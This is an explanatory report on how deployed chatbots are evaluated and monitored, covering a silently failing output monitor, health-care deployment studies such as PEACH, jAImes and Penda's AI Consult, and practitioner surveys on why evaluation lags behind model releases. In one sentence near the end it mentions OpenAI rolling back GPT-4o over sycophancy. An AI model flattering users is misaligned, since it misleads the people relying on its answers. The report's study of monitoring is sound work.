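There is little evidence of how well the tools work. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a tool or method, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. Most of the unevaluated claims come from vendors' websites, which often give customer numbers instead, and these don't measure how many failures a tool misses. The review left out tools whose terms restrict research or comparison, so its counts don't describe the whole market.

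### Who checks the monitor

Monitoring software can itself fail silently. If a fault stops all alerts, the retailer sees the same screen as on a day without problems.

Wu built the digest monitor because people had been better than software at finding silent failures. In an earlier study of the same system, people found about 70% of these failures by reading the output as a user would, while thousands of automated tests passed. The monitor has five fixed rules based on past incidents, such as one that looks for error codes in text meant for readers. When a rule fires, a model judges the text and must quote its evidence. The software discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the text.

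Wu tested the monitor by switching off one detector at a time and rerunning the old incident that detector was supposed to catch. In all six cases the incident went undetected, which showed that each detector was needed to catch its incident. This was a sensible precaution, because 67 checks elsewhere in the system had once run empty commands for months.

With every detector on, the monitor caught all six known cases and raised no false alarm on four good texts. It missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. Of the system's 24 past incidents, 16, such as a program stopping without a message, had left nothing in the text for a reader to notice.

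Wu set the rules for analysing the live trial before examining the results. The trial produced 12 usable days and no alerts. A monitor's *precision* is the share of its alerts that are correct, which is zero divided by zero when there are no alerts. Wu therefore reports precision as undefined, as the rules required, and doesn't present the lack of alerts as a success. It could mean that there were no problems to detect or that the monitor was unable to detect them.

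The monitor itself failed silently ten times during development. For five days it examined three disabled jobs and recorded success each time. Its judge once received only the beginning of a text and reported that the text was cut off. Automated tests added invented failures to the real history for about two months. The setting meant to turn on alerts was not connected to the program, and after Wu fixed it, the alerts carried the right label but still did not affect the scores. People found all ten faults by reading the monitor's reports sceptically, tracing its data and examining its code; its ordinary operation revealed none of them.

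Reviewers later examined what each of the system's other checks would report if the thing it verified had already failed. One check would have passed even if somebody had deleted the entire audit log. A weekly health check had passed for three months while testing the backup model instead of the main one.

Wu ran, judged and wrote about a single system, and an AI model helped build the monitor and draft the paper, so we can't infer much about other monitors from the number of failures. But most of these faults could occur just as easily in a shop's monitoring.

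The retailer can guard against several monitoring failures by planting known errors. Each day it could add ten old replies that state the wrong return period to the queue its model judge scores, with a hidden label that keeps them out of the statistics. If the judge normally flags about eight and one morning flags none, the monitor is broken. The retailer should also compare the number of replies scored each day with the number in the sample, and send a test alert through to the phone of the person who should answer it.

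## What deployment studies have and have not measured

Outsiders rarely see the results of a retailer's monitoring. To learn how chatbots perform in use, they depend on *deployment studies*, which are published research on chatbots that real users consult for their own purposes. Many of the most detailed studies come from health care, where researchers already had established ways to run trials and judge harm.

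### Real users with their own questions

Much of the research on chatbots does not study real use. A benchmark puts fixed questions to a model and scores the answers. Other studies use invented cases, such as a patient with a list of symptoms. In laboratory trials, researchers give recruited participants a situation to deal with, as Bean and colleagues did with medical scenarios in Britain.

In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six public chatbots 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease, once each. Five clinicians rated the 252 answers, and a majority of them judged 30 (11.9%) potentially unsafe. The usual faults were incomplete information about medicines and advice on fluids that wasn't tailored enough to the individual patient. The 11.9% doesn't measure how often patients receive unsafe advice, because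 the researchers chose questions to cover eight subjects and did not weight them by how often patients ask them. The study also involved no patients and allowed no follow-up questions.

Some studies fall between laboratory testing and ordinary use. For example, researchers may test a chatbot by silent running, in which users don't see its answers, or recruit and pay people to use one at home for weeks.

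### Five kinds of endpoint

An *endpoint* is the quantity that a study sets out to measure. The endpoints in deployment studies can be ranked by how close they come to what happens to people. For the refund assistant, they would be:

1. **Answer quality:** the reply gives the correct return period.
2. **Satisfaction:** the customer rates the chat highly.
3. **Time and volume:** the chat is short and closes the customer's ticket.
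4. **Behaviour:** the customer doesn't post back a kettle that the shop will refuse.
5. **Outcomes and harms:** customers get the refunds they are entitled to, and nobody loses money because of a wrong answer.

As the 90-day answer showed, a good result on one endpoint doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. Outcomes matter most but are the hardest to study. They take time to appear and depend on much besides the chatbot, and serious harms may be so rare that a study needs tens of thousands of users to detect a difference. Answer quality is a sensible place to start because it is quicker to measure and easier to trace to the chatbot.

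### Answer quality in real use

PEACH is a chatbot for staff at Singapore General Hospital who assess patients before surgery. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with summaries of 35 hospital protocols in its input. Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, tested it by silent running, in which five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual before putting their questions to the chatbot. Anaesthetists graded the answers against the hospital's guidelines first, then international ones, and relied on expert consensus where neither covered the question.

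The paper describes 240 clinical scenarios, but the staff asked only 80 questions. The researchers later submitted each question twice more to see whether the answers were consistent. PEACH answered 78 of the 80 correctly the first time, and 232 of the 240 answers were correct.

In one case, staff should have stopped the diabetes drug empagliflozin three days before surgery, but all three answers gave one day. The protocol had a three-day rule for this family of drugs, but its only named example was dapagliflozin. After the team added empagliflozin by name and asked the question again, all three answers were correct. That raised the total to 235 correct answers out of 240, or 97.9%, which the paper reports as significantly better than 95%.

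The repair was useful, and silent running revealed the fault before it affected any patient. The statistical claim is weaker because it treats three answers to the same question as independent evidence, and the improvement comes from repeating a question that the team had just fixed. After the repair, PEACH answered 76 of the 80 questions correctly all three times, which is exactly 95%.

The figures for harm and usefulness also look better in the summary than in the details. The paper defines a hallucination as an error that could harm a patient and reports one in 240 answers after the repair. But its list of hallucinations includes five answers that the repair did not affect. Two wrongly advised stopping the arthritis drug methotrexate, and another approved a telephone assessment for a patient with an unclear heart history. The paper also says PEACH would help staff make better or faster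 decisions 95% of the time, but its table shows that this figure includes "neutral" ratings. Two junior doctors gave all the ratings.

A larger study followed a chatbot that patients use without supervision. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of the fixed version of jAImes, a free information service from a German foundation. The chatbot bases its medical answers on 221 curated documents and has instructions not to diagnose, recommend doses or change treatment.

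After the 129 days, a language model from outside the live system rated every conversation, judging 88.6% good, 11.0% partially adequate and 0.4% inadequate. The researchers reviewed 224 conversations that this model had flagged or users had rated badly, and sent 45 of them to two neurologists. The neurologists confirmed five critical failures. Users had expressed suicidal thoughts in three of these. The chatbot gave emergency contacts in two of those three conversations, though not in the way its protocol required, and gave none in the third.

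The neurologists also read 100 randomly chosen conversations that the judge had rated good, and found critical errors in four (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 9.8%). In one, the chatbot recommended an unsuitable drug for Parkinson's dementia, and in another it confused a levodopa preparation with a different medicine. At a rate of 4%, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations rated good would contain critical errors, and plausibly anywhere from 29 to 177. The judge's flags and the users' complaints had led to five such conversations, so the random sample was the most informative part of the study.

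Lange and colleagues had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether patients would have found better information elsewhere. It also didn't track their health. The developer of jAImes and the president of the foundation are among the authors, but neither took part in judging the failures. Nobody monitored the conversations as they happened, and the service was anonymous, so no one could contact the person whose suicidal message had received no proper response.

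### Satisfaction and time saved

Some chatbots are meant mainly to save staff time. PreA interviews hospital patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the specialist. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

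Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Doctors spent slightly longer reading the reports, which reduced the time they saved to about 1.1 minutes per patient. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot first, so their total time answering questions and talking to a doctor went up. That may be worthwhile in a hospital where people wait over half an hour anyway.

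Patients who used PreA also rated communication with their doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44, but they knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. Doctors rated the report's usefulness for coordinating care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it, but the comparison report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have been more useful. Consultations became shorter, but the trial's endpoints did not include whether patients got the right diagnosis or recovered, so it is unclear whether anything important was lost.

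In July 2025, The Straits Times' *AI chatbot to help SGH save money, time with pre-surgery assessments* (2025) reported that the chatbot, PEACH, was projected to save the hospital up to 660 hours of doctors' time a year, worth $200,000. A randomised trial by Ke, Yang Ong and colleagues (2025), published nine days earlier, had measured no significant reduction in overall documentation time, though it found savings in some subgroups, including 5.77 minutes for patients of moderate complexity.

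A later review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, notes that the PEACH trial's financial benefits were modelled estimates, not savings the hospital had achieved. It also criticises the analysis of the trial's 272 encounters with 14 doctors. In 26 of them, the doctor was supposed to have PEACH but didn't use it, and the researchers counted these as encounters without PEACH. If doctors skipped the chatbot for unusually simple or difficult patients, the two groups were no longer comparable.

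*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study in customer service, covers 5,172 support agents whose company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The gradual introduction allowed a comparison between agents with the tool and agents still without it. Those with it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in speed and quality, while the quality of the most skilled agents' work fell slightly. But agents could discard bad suggestions, so these results don't show how often a chatbot would be wrong if it answered customers directly.

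Evidence on chatbots that answer customers directly often comes from the companies that run them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%, but it gave no error rate or controlled comparison.

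*Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a more rigorous comparison of similar work, at a hospital reception desk. Wan and colleagues randomly assigned 2,164 outpatients in China to a nurse alone or a nurse with a chatbot adapted to the site. Patients had to repeat questions in 3.2% of cases with the chatbot and 14.4% without it, and they were more satisfied when the nurse had the chatbot. The nurse remained involved, so this is evidence for the combination of nurse and chatbot.

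GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance from the British government's website. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service reported on a pilot with about 1,000 invited users. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a government website, and mentioned a few hallucinations without giving a rate.

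### Engagement, behaviour and symptoms

Many studies measure how often and how long people use a chatbot, because it can help only those who use it, but these measurements give little evidence of whether it does help. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested both use and benefit. They recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression through a website that pays people to take part in research. For six weeks, 322 of them had access to Limbic Care, an app with a therapy chatbot. The rest had a digital workbook with the same exercises, and the analysis includes 209 of them.

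People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long. Anxiety and depression improved by about the same amount in the app and workbook groups, and the number of adverse events did not differ. Because both groups received the same exercises, this was a demanding test of the chatbot itself. If the comparison group had received nothing, the app might have looked effective even if the exercises produced all the improvement.

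Anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but the sessions may not have caused the difference. People who felt motivated or had already begun to improve may have been more likely to choose them. The trial also excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, so it offers little evidence about the app's safety for the people who might be in most danger. Most of the authors work for Limbic, which makes the app.

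An earlier study from the same company, Habicht and colleagues' *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, had better results in a different setting. It followed 244 patients in group therapy in Britain's National Health Service. According to Artsi and colleagues, patients with the app recovered more often than those with standard worksheets, and their dropout rate from therapy was 23 percentage points lower. The study was observational, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The app may also work better alongside a therapist than alone. Only 19.3% of its users were still engaged with it by week six, which makes it harder to credit the app with all of the benefit.

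Pooled results for therapy chatbots are mixed too. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined eight studies with 1,161 participants and found no significant effect on anxiety. Ten studies with 1,301 participants showed a moderate improvement in depression, though their results varied considerably. Some of these chatbots may not have used a language model.

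Staff can also ignore a chatbot's work. In a study by Garcia and colleagues, again summarised by Artsi and colleagues, 197 American clinicians were given draft replies to patients' messages and used an average of 20% of the drafts. The time they spent on their inboxes didn't change significantly, although they reported less workload and exhaustion. Measuring only the quality of the drafts would not have shown that most of them went unused.

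The largest studies of chatbot use often don't measure outcomes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a large sample of messages with an automated system that kept them hidden from the researchers. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Nearly 80% of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing. These figures can help an operator decide what to test, but they don't show whether the guidance was correct or what people did with it.

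### A trial that measured patients' outcomes

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from Penda Health's AI Consult, a tool that only clinicians see. Penda runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It displays a green, yellow or red signal and offers advice, which the officer can ignore.

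In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the decision support system and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors who did not know each patient's group decided whether treatment had failed.

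Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in failures but doesn't show whether the tool reduced them. More patients were lost to follow-up with the tool (61) than without it (29), which adds some uncertainty because each group had only about 100 failures.

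The same trial had much clearer results on measures less directly tied to patients' health, and on those alone the tool would have looked like a clear success. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. Diagnoses and notes also improved. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the better records may partly reflect the model's wording.

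One reason for the small effect on patients may be that officers often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts examined 1,000 outputs with red signals and rated 918 safe or mostly safe and 42 unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. A study of the model alone would not have shown how often officers followed its advice.

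The trial also counted serious harms. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. There were too few events to rule out a rare danger. The researchers cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare clinical events.

### What reviews of the research found

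Reviews have found few studies of chatbots in use, though the counts depend on what each review included. Artsi and colleagues searched for studies published up to April 2025 on language models in working clinics and found only four. One model extracted data from records and another drafted messages for clinicians, so patients used the model in at most two of the studies. Artsi and colleagues also reported a lack of monitoring after deployment and found that studies used different denominators and time periods, which makes their results hard to combine. Their count is now out of date because the Penda, PreA and Parkinson's studies appeared later.

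*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) covers eight studies, most of them of prototypes. None tested whether the chatbot kept track of the conversation, and only two described any way for it to remember earlier messages. This is a serious omission because users may return throughout a long illness. Laban and colleagues had already shown that models often do worse when information arrives over several messages.

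Studies of chatbots meant to change health behaviour have similar limits. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* reviewed 13 studies, with a median of 66 participants. Only three objectively measured how much people moved, and only two followed people over time. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* covered 38 studies of chatbots for conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Relatively few described in enough detail their prompts, safety rules or procedures for referring patients to a human.

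Reviews can also make harms sound more or less common than they are. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* reviewed 27 studies of mental-health chatbots and reported failures to detect a crisis in 78% of them. Because the percentage counts studies, one with a single failure in 10,000 conversations would count the same as one with failures in half its conversations. The figure suggests that the problem is widespread but does not measure the risk to an individual user.

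### Which gaps remain

Some published studies report harm rates, but they measure different things. Lange and colleagues found critical errors in four of 100 conversations, and Ke and colleagues counted errors that could have harmed a patient. Neither figure is a count of people harmed. Agweyu and colleagues counted events that happened to patients, but those patients dealt with a clinician rather than directly with the model. The rate of actual harm from chatbots that advise people directly is still mostly unknown.

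A clearer gap is the lack of results after a model update. The PreA team froze its chatbot before enrolling patients, and the jAImes team kept its system unchanged for 129 days. Both decisions made the results easier to interpret. The jAImes team then replaced one of its two language models and its document search software, and retested the conversation in which the chatbot had offered no crisis contacts. The emergency response now worked, but that doesn't show whether four in 100 is still a fair estimate of critical errors in the conversations rated good. PEACH's improvement came from a change to a protocol, with the same model, so it doesn't show the effect of a model update either.

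PreA's main measures ended with the consultation, the Penda trial followed patients for 14 days and the Limbic trial lasted six weeks. These periods are too short to show whether clinicians lose skills when they rely on a tool, a possibility that Agweyu and colleagues raise, or whether patients gradually come to trust a chatbot too much.

Researchers know somewhat more about people who stop using a chatbot. Habicht's study reported the fall in engagement, and the Limbic trial recorded how often people opened the app. The jAImes team had no lasting identifier for each user, so it couldn't distinguish a person who gave up after one bad answer from one who came back every week under a new session.

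Researchers have not consistently examined differences between groups of users. Tao and colleagues found shorter consultations across groups defined by age, sex, education and income, but patients with high incomes did not report a significant improvement in how attentive the doctor seemed. The trial admitted only people who could communicate by mobile phone, which probably excluded some of those who would struggle most with a chatbot. Lange and colleagues did not assess fairness, and their users were mostly older German speakers. None of these studies compared answer quality between languages. Such comparisons matter because the Spanish version of the Utah smoking chatbot failed a test that the English version passed.

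Outside researchers can seldom check the original conversations. The jAImes logs are closed, although other researchers can request aggregated data. The Penda team, by contrast, promised to publish, within a year, anonymised notes, model advice and outcomes for the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed. Other researchers could then check whether they agree with the experts, which they can't do from summary figures.

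The cost of monitoring is also missing. Agweyu and colleagues put the model's cost at $0.04 per patient, less than the average saving of $0.15 on antibiotics. But the $0.04 covers only the text the model processed, not the people who check its advice. Lange and colleagues describe every step of their review but don't give the hours or the cost, which a foundation planning a similar service would need to know. If each conversation took ten minutes to read, the initial review, the specialists' review and the random sample would have taken about 60 hours in total.

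### Why better studies are difficult

Researchers have good reasons for some of these omissions. Lange and colleagues argue that nobody can fully anonymise patients' own descriptions of their illnesses without losing the clinical meaning. They also kept the service anonymous after discovering the missed suicidal message, because anonymity makes it easier for people to disclose things they are ashamed of. Publishing the logs or tracking each user could therefore make the service less useful. Group summaries such as Clio's wouldn't let an outsider check a particular medical error.

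Researchers can publish counts without violating users' privacy. The jAImes study reported the number of conversations, how many the specialists read and how many critical errors they found, without releasing any conversations. A shop or government office could do the same, and could also invite a few outside experts to read a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

The number of people needed is a stronger objection to trials that measure outcomes. The Penda team planned its trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, before allowing for dropouts. Few organisations can phone that many people twice. Demanding such a trial for every chatbot that explains parking permits would be unreasonable, because a wrong answer usually does limited damage and experts can check the reply against the rules. The case for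 measuring outcomes is much stronger when a chatbot discusses medicines or suicidal thoughts.

Chatbots also change faster than studies of them can be published. The PEACH silent run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Penda trial used GPT-4o, both far behind current models. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their result a benchmark for its time. Freezing a chatbot for a long trial may deny users a better version, but if the team updates it, they may no longer know what they are testing. Repeating a small part of the study after each update is a reasonable compromise. For example, the jAImes team could have its neurologists read another 100 conversations whenever it changes a model. A sample that small would reveal only large changes, but it would be better than relying on results from a version that has been replaced.

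The table compares the main studies on the five kinds of endpoint. A dash means the endpoint was not among the study's main published results.

| Study and users | Comparison | Answer quality | Satisfaction | Time and volume | Behaviour | Outcomes and harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEACH silent run, clinicians: Ke and colleagues (2024) | Senior doctors' decisions | 78 of 80 correct at first attempt | High ratings from two doctors | – | – | – |
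| PEACH trial, clinicians: Ke and colleagues (2025) | Work without PEACH | Quality of documentation | User acceptance | No significant overall saving | – | – |
| jAImes, patients: Lange and colleagues | None | Critical errors in 4 of 100 conversations rated good | 88.7% of ratings positive; users rated 13% of conversations | Use and response times only | – | – |
| PreA, patients: Tao and colleagues | Random assignment | Experts rated the reports | Higher with PreA | Consultations 28.7% shorter | No detectable change in doctors' notes | – |
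| Limbic Care, paid recruits: McFadyen and colleagues | Random assignment to app or workbook | – | User feedback | Used for 3.8 times as long | Opened 2.4 times as often | Symptoms and adverse events similar |
| AI Consult, clinicians: Agweyu and colleagues | Random assignment of clinical officers | 42 of 1,000 red-signal outputs unsafe to some degree | No difference among patients | Median visit 11 minutes in both groups | Better notes; advice often not fully followed | No significant difference in treatment failure |
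| Support assistant, human agents: Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Agents without the tool | – | – | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Fewer customers asked for a manager | – |
| GOV.UK Chat, public: Government Digital Service | None | Not accurate enough; no hallucination rate | Just under 65% satisfied | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT, public: Chatterji and colleagues | None | – | – | Topics and growth of use | – | – |

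## Whether practice lags behind the models, and why

The jAImes team kept its chatbot unchanged for 129 days so that its results would describe a single system. Few businesses would wait that long. People who build products on language models often make the vague complaint that evaluation lags behind the models. A testable version is that teams release and change chatbots faster than they can establish how well the chatbots work.

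Suppose the retailer wants to know whether each new prompt has lowered the refund assistant's pass rate by three points. That can take 870 cases and 174 hours of reading, or almost nine weeks if the two employees who read the replies have 20 hours a week between them. A retailer that changes its prompt every two weeks will have released four more versions by then, while one that changes it twice a year will have the answer well before the next change, with the same staff and tests. Evidence that evaluation is difficult therefore isn't enough to show that practice lags behind the models, because that also depends on how often teams make changes.

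### What practitioners report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and analysed the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 such systems. The study ran from April to November 2025. According to the paper's summary, 74% of these systems depend primarily on human evaluation, and 75% of teams use no formal benchmarks.

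Every survey question was optional, and 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods, so the 74% represents 23 people. The 75% represents 15 of the 20 interviewed teams. With random samples this small, the true shares could plausibly range from 57% to 86% and from 53% to 89%, respectively. The samples were also not random, since respondents came from a Berkeley conference, an online course, a meetup and professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

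Respondents could also tick several methods, and 52% ticked model judges, so human checking may not be the main method for the 74% who use it. The 15 teams without a benchmark, meaning a reference set, evaluated their systems through A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring, so they learned much of what they knew after release.

Not all of these agents resembled chatbots. In the survey, 92.5% mainly served people, but 15 of the 20 discussed in the interviews could work in the background, with nobody waiting for a reply.

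In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, an older study of product teams at Microsoft, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people and emailed a survey to 12,878. They received 332 responses, of which 182 concerned language models. Fewer than 3% responded, so the people who answered may differ a good deal from those who didn't.

Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of the Microsoft figures. They write that the teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original study, 76.6% is the share of respondents who reported any manual effort, and 36.3% is the share who saw a lack of proper evaluation, or inconsistent evaluation, as a problem. The original results are much less alarming. The study also found that 46.5% of respondents reported that teams tend to choose their metrics ad hoc.

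The survey also asked which remedies people had tried.

| Practice | Share of respondents who had tried it |
|---|---|
| Using a model judge for subjective qualities | 50.6% |
| Setting team standards for evaluation | 48.7% |
| Comparing versions in A/B tests | 36.7% |
| Sending automatic alerts when something goes wrong | 36.4% |
| Running offline evaluations on a schedule | 29.6% |

Almost everyone who had tried these practices found them at least somewhat useful. Yet in 2024, many teams at a rich and experienced company had not tried fairly ordinary precautions, though all the interviewed teams used staged rollouts.

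Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, and 17 of them had collected evaluation results that they could not turn into improvements, a problem the researchers call the *results-actionability gap*. The practitioners worked in organisations of all sizes, including some with fewer than five people. One participant had asked developers what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how well its answers are supported by the retrieved documents. The best answer was to "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

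The most recent evidence is more encouraging in some respects. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of coding agents between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80 more. Teams increasingly defined their evaluations early and used the results to steer development. One team built benchmarks for almost every feature, and another had data scientists run evaluations after every deployment. Yet 18 of the 20 interviewees described lacking a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Fifteen of the interviewees worked for large technology companies, which probably invest more in evaluation than a shop or a clinic does.

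All four studies rely on what people said about their own work. Together they make it very likely that many teams release products without knowing how good those products are. None of the studies compared how quickly teams release changes with how quickly they evaluate them.

### How NIST gathered its list of barriers

Practitioners and researchers give five main reasons for a lag: the right answer depends on the use, ground truth is late or missing, models and prompts change faster than test sets, teams cannot trace faults to a component, and monitoring costs money and earns little. NIST's report on monitoring includes testimony supporting most of these reasons.

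NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of its AI consortium. Those figures add up to 216, but the report gives the total as more than 250. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are near-verbatim. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the 87 papers it reviewed.

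The organisers asked directly about gaps, barriers and concerns, so they were bound to get a list of problems. Rao and colleagues don't say how many attendees raised each complaint. Their report is good evidence that practitioners run into these problems, but not of how common the problems are or which matter most.

### Right answers are specific to each use

For one practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues, who worked on filtering media content, a list of banned words was little help with a music catalogue, because song lyrics contain all of them and one artist is called Child Abuse. Another participant found public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. Each team therefore has to write its own tests. Two teams told Pan and colleagues that this can take months in regulated fields where no public data exist. An attendee at NIST's workshops complained that it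 was hard to build a monitoring platform many teams could share, because every use had its own metrics.

However, teams with different answers can still use the same method to collect them. Pan and colleagues saw teams in human resources, infrastructure and data analysis arrive at much the same routine. Each team agreed on answers to a first set of questions, collected real interactions and had experts extend the set. A specific use can also be easier to test than a general one. The retailer's tests have to cover its returns policy, while OpenAI's have to cover anything that ChatGPT's users might bring up. The need for specific tests explains why a new team starts out behind, but not why a team that already has a good reference set would still be behind.

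### Ground truth is late or missing

One system in the study by Pan and colleagues helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. Its team learns about mistakes only from their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in a patient's approval. Rao and colleagues cite research that found verified answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable after deployment.

The effect of a delay in finding errors depends on how often the system changes. If a retailer discovers wrong refunds after 30 days and edits its prompt every ten days, each error it finds comes from a prompt three versions old. If the log records prompt versions, an engineer can trace the error to the right one, but that version will already have caused wrong refunds.

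Teams can often find out sooner whether a reply was right by paying someone to check it. At the retailer, an employee can compare a reply with the returns policy the same day instead of waiting for the accounts department. The consequences for the customer take longer to appear, but for a question as simple as the return period, a correct reply is a good guide to them. The delay is a much more serious problem for a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice, where even an expert may not know at the time whether the advice was right.

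Coding is one of the easiest uses to check because a program can test an agent's code in minutes, but even fast feedback has limits. One builder interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that teams use existing tests as the standard because they are already available, and that an outdated test may reject a better solution. Tests of whether code works also give little indication of whether other programmers can maintain it.

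### Models and prompts change faster than test sets

Lyu and colleagues use the phrase "change nothing, change everything" for cases where a supplier updates its model and an agent behaves differently, although the agent's builders have altered nothing. Rules that a team wrote to help a weaker model may also hold back a stronger one. One participant said that public tests stopped being a useful reference within about three months because developers deliberately optimised for them. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues ran old models alongside new ones because upgrades could break its workflows.

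A new model doesn't change the retailer's returns policy, though. A test case that expects "30 days" stays valid until the retailer changes that policy, so the team has to rerun the test but not rewrite it. The retailer also decides when to edit its own prompt and, if the supplier offers dated versions, roughly when to switch models.

Rerunning tests takes little work only if software can score the replies. Software can check whether a chatbot states the return period correctly, so a retailer that falls behind on testing that answer has probably neglected to automate the check, as most of the Microsoft respondents had in 2024. When employees have to read each reply, every new model adds another 174 hours of work, and the pace of change is a much more convincing explanation for falling behind.

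### Faults cannot be traced to a component

A team in the study by van der Maden and colleagues asked a varied group of people to try its chatbot, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team took her seriously but could not tell whether to change the tone set by the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Other participants in the study also struggled to work out what to fix. One said that a score of 4.6 out of ten did not show what to improve, and another had seen failures that arose from a combination of six components.

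The researchers recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. This works well when a single repair removes the fault. But suppose the help pages still include the expired holiday terms and somebody has also typed "90 days" into the system prompt. If either mistake is enough to produce the wrong answer, the chatbot will still give it after the team corrects only one, and the team may wrongly conclude that the mistake it corrected was harmless. Still, a team can often undo a change without understanding it. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o while its explanation of the sycophancy was still tentative.

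Faults that nobody can trace contribute to a lag in testing only if they discourage people from measuring. A team that knows its chatbot has got worse but can't find the cause has already measured how well it works, and now needs a way to repair it. It seems plausible that such faults do discourage measurement, given that one participant described colleagues who responded to late evaluation results by releasing the product anyway and promising to deal with the problem later.

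### Monitoring costs money and earns little

Any team could avoid a lag by releasing less often, so explaining a lag requires a reason why teams don't. Attendees at NIST's workshops said that developers have little incentive to build monitoring if customers won't pay extra for it. They also said that qualified people are hard to hire and that getting permission to run a field study can take months. An interviewee of Lyu and colleagues thought that running a full set of agent tests after every change was prohibitively expensive. Another had seen people spend a lot of time building realistic test environments, work that nobody notices because the end result is only a dataset and a score.

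Failures also cost money. If the refund assistant promises a 90-day refund period to 500 customers a day, and one in ten of them gets a £35 refund they aren't owed, the retailer loses £1,750 a day. One employee can read 400 random replies in 20 hours, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. On these invented but reasonable figures, checking quickly pays for itself.

However, a retailer has more incentive to detect refunds its assistant wrongly grants than those it wrongly refuses. A wrongly granted refund loses the retailer money, which an accountant may notice, while a wrongly refused one leaves the customer with the loss and makes the retailer's accounts look slightly better. A retailer that monitors only its own losses will get better at finding the first kind of error and may never look for the second. If this reasoning is right, practice should lag most where someone other than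 the operator bears the loss, but none of the surveys covered this.

### Are informal checks good enough?

Twelve of the 19 practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues began with "vibe checks", trying out the product and judging the answers by feel. Earlier researchers tended to regard this as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. Van der Maden's team argues that it is a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies, whose users disagree about quality and whose scores don't lead to fixes. If so, it is wrong for surveys to count manual checking as a sign that practice is behind.

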